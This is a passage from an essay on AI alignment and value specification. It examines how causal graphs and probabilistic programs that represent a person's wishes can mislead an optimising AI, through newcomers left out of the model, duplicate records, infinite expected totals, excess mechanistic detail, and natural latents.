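While the village has ten people, the two versions agree. Then two more people move in, and an AI considers whether to move a rubbish dump next to their houses:

| Plan | First ten people | Two newcomers | Sum of the ten nodes | Sum over everyone |
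|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dump where it is | 6 each | 6 each | 60 | 72 |
| Move it next to the newcomers | 7 each | 0 each | 70 | 70 |

An AI that maximizes the sum of the graph's ten nodes moves the dump, and one that maximizes the sum over everyone leaves it where it is. Because the graph omits the newcomers' interests, any plan that shifts harm from the first ten people to the newcomers raises the graph's total, however large the harm becomes.

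De Blanc's method would not fix this. It gives each state of the twelve-person village an average of the values of ten-person states. No ten-person state is worth more than 100, so no twelve-person state can be either, even one in which everyone has a welfare of 10. The calculation would also be enormous. If welfare takes only whole-number values, the ten-person village has about 26 billion possible states and the twelve-person village has about 3 trillion.

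Adding spare nodes to the graph for newcomers would help only until those nodes were used up. A single node for total welfare could replace the ten nodes and cover any number of people, but its value would be 72 whether twelve people were each at 6 or eleven were at 6.5 and one was at 0.5. If the villagers later decided that nobody should fall below 3, they couldn't use the model to apply that rule, because it doesn't record each person's welfare.

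The program's sum is also 72 in both cases, so the sum alone is no fairer than the single node. But the program's trace contains each person's welfare, so the villagers can add a rule about the worst-off person without knowing who that will be. A program that kept only the total would lose this information, as the single node does.

If the number of people can vary, a program also has to specify whether to maximize total or average welfare. This choice makes no difference in the ten-node graph, because with exactly ten people the average is always a tenth of the total. But suppose a plan would bring 30 more people to the village of twelve, each with a welfare of 2, and leave everyone else at 6. The total would rise from 72 to 132, while the average would fall from 6 to about 3.1. Someone whose wish concerned ten particular neighbours has not told us whether they would prefer the higher total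 or the higher average.

The program can also leave things out. A sum over people gives no weight to the village's dogs, just as the ten nodes give none to the newcomers. Somebody has to decide that the dogs matter and define welfare for them before the program can include them.

### One person with two records

A sum of welfare over everyone counts each person once only if the model matches each record to the right person. Suppose one of the twelve villagers appears twice in an AI's records, as "Ann Lee" on a clinic's list and "A. Lee" on a list of taxpayers. If the program adds up welfare over records, it gives her interests twice the weight of anyone else's.

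A hypothetical medical treatment would raise the welfare of each person who receives it by 3, but giving it to the people in these two records would lower another villager's welfare by 5. If the records describe two people, the net gain is 1 (6 − 5). If both describe Ann, and a second dose does nothing, the net loss is 2 (3 − 5). An AI that sums over records would go ahead in either case.

A program with identity uncertainty can weight the two possibilities by their probabilities. If the chance that the records describe one person is 70 percent, the expected change is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 = −1.1, so the AI should not go ahead. It should go ahead only if that chance is below one third. The AI could also make the opposite mistake by merging the records of a father and son who share a name, which would leave one of them out of the sum.

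Writing the wish as a program doesn't prevent these errors by itself. Because Church treats each name as a separate object, a sum over names would count Ann twice unless the programmer separated people from their records. A graph can represent the uncertainty too, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each pair of records matches. Ten records would need 45 such variables, and many combinations of their values would be impossible. For instance, if record 1 matches record 2 and record 2 matches record 3, then 1 must match 3.

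### When the expected total is infinite

If there is no limit to how many people might exist, the expected total can be infinite. Suppose a program gives a probability of 1/2 to there being two people, 1/4 to four, 1/8 to eight, and so on, so that 2ᵏ people exist with probability 2⁻ᵏ. These probabilities add up to one. If everyone has a welfare of 1, the expected total is:

```
2 × 1/2  +  4 × 1/4  +  8 × 1/8  + ...  =  1 + 1 + 1 + ...
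```

Every run of the program produces a finite number of people, but the sum has no limit. Averaging over many runs doesn't give a stable answer either, because the average tends to rise by about one each time we double the number of runs.

An AI that maximizes this expected total can't rank its plans properly. Doubling everyone's welfare leaves the expected total infinite, so the AI has no reason to do it. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a population also has an infinite expected total, so the AI prefers it to any finite benefit to the twelve people in the village. If a coin toss decides whether everyone has a welfare of 1 or −1, the positive and negative parts are both infinite, and the expected total is undefined.

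With ten welfare nodes, each between 0 and 10, the expected total can never exceed 100, which is an advantage of a fixed list. A program can also bound the expected total by setting a maximum number of people, but the choice of maximum then matters a great deal. If we ignore populations above 2²⁰, or about a million, the expected total falls from infinity to 20, even though the program produces larger ones less than once in a million runs. If we ignore only populations above about two million, the expected total is 21.

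A cap on the number of objects can thus have almost no effect on a model's predictions and still determine its recommendations. In Kemp and colleagues' model of an urn, for example, raising the maximum from 1,000 balls to 10,000 would lower the chance of drawing the same ball twice in a row only from 22 to 17 percent, but would raise the expected number of balls from about 134 to about 1,022. If each ball represents a person, the expected number matters most, and experiments on people's predictions are unlikely to determine it.

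The total also stays finite if large populations are so improbable that they contribute little, as in the urn with a Poisson average of 6, or if value levels off as the population grows, so that the second million people count for less than the first. Assuming that large populations are so improbable is a claim about the world, which may be wrong. Assuming that value levels off is a moral judgment that many people would reject.

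### Knowing that smoking causes cancer

The targets in these examples may contain too little, but a program can also contain more than the person knows. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001) point out that knowledge such as "smoking causes lung cancer" often comes from observing that the cause and effect occur together. A graph can represent this knowledge with one arrow, and the person may be unable to add any detail.

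Even when people assume a mechanism, it may add very little to the graph. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes experiments in which people judged how likely a smoker was to have impaired lungs. They gave a higher probability if the smoker also had damaged blood vessels, but not if the smoker was short of money. This is probably because people think smoking harms lungs and blood vessels in the same way, such as by damaging cells, but costs money in a different way. Adding one node for cell damage, between smoking and its two medical effects, is enough to explain these answers without simulating a cell.

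People are also poor judges of how much detail they know. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), whose study of crossbows and helicopters came up earlier, asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), people then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

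People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the items, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. They overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same illusion for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

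People can be familiar with an object, such as a bicycle, while knowing few details about it. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to identify the correct position of a bicycle's chain. According to NPR Illinois (2015), over a quarter chose wrongly in one study and 43 percent in another. Some of the wrong answers showed the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

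A program that simulates a bicycle part by part must specify where the chain goes. If the programmer places it correctly, the program includes knowledge that many people lack. If the programmer copies a person's mistake, the simulated bicycle won't steer, even though that person expects real bicycles to steer. For most purposes, people's knowledge of bicycles amounts to a few arrows in a causal graph, such as one from pedalling to moving forward. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work.

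The extra detail in a probabilistic program can mislead an AI that acts on our behalf. Suppose someone wants to avoid lung cancer, and a programmer represents that person's knowledge of smoking with a program in which tar does all the damage. An AI that relied on this program would conclude that the person should be happy with tar-free cigarettes. A causal graph with only an arrow from smoking to cancer would give no reason to think that removing tar makes smoking safe, so the AI would have to use its own medical knowledge.

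Programs don't have to be this detailed. A single line that makes cancer more likely for smokers contains no more than the arrow from smoking to cancer. The risk of too much detail comes from whoever writes the program. That may be a language model that fills every gap with a plausible mechanism, much as Wong and colleagues' system filled in brief descriptions of sports.

We also can't rely on people to notice the additions. Someone shown a detailed model of a bicycle might sincerely agree that it matches their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests that a better check is to have people write their own explanation before they see the model.

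### Variables that two models must share

We could also look for concepts that translate well whatever form the human model takes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are a function of another's. Their theorem concerns only probabilities, so each agent's model could be a graph, a program or something else.

They call the agents Alice and Bob. Alice could be the human and Bob the AI. The theorem makes three assumptions:

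- Both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two batches of measurements.
- They agree on how to divide the evidence into those parts.
- Each agent's latent variables account for everything the two parts have in common. Once we know the latents, one part tells us nothing more about the other.

Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob might use if and only if it can also be worked out from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container closely approximates one. Measuring any moderately large region gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, observing the molecules in one region adds almost nothing to what we know about those in a distant one.

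If Alice can work out her latent from either part, it is information that the parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. Conversely, if Bob's latent always contains Alice's, then hers must be a function of each part, because Bob could use either part as his latent. Once we know one part, we can learn nothing more from it about the other.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, except when the coin is close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

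In tug-of-war, the theorem implies that a player's strength should be among the easiest of a coach's concepts to translate. Suppose a gauge records how hard Bob pulls in 1,000 matches. As before, his strength is fixed and he occasionally slacks. We can work out his strength from the most common reading in either half of the record. Once we know his strength, knowing when he slacked in one half doesn't help us predict when he slacked in the other. His strength is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and an AI that meets the theorem's assumptions must contain enough information to work it out.

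But the first 500 readings can't reveal whether Bob slacked in match 700. The coach might do better to divide the evidence differently, for example into recordings of match 700 from two cameras. If either recording alone is enough to show whether Bob slacked, and the AI's latents account for everything the recordings share, those latents must determine whether he did.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet for an AI that we want to learn from. We often use such a system because it predicts better than we do, but the theorem requires its predictions to match ours, at least about the two parts in question. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that we can calculate from either part with the same result and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Most pairs of observations have no such quantity.

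Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't supply it. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to find out which words refer to which natural latents. Their conditions also don't involve interventions, so causal abstraction would need a separate test.

Some things people value may not meet the theorem's conditions. If one of the villagers is in pain and hides it well, the evidence may not have two separate parts that each reveal it. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that an AI's model represents the pain at all, even though wanting everyone to be well includes caring about that pain.
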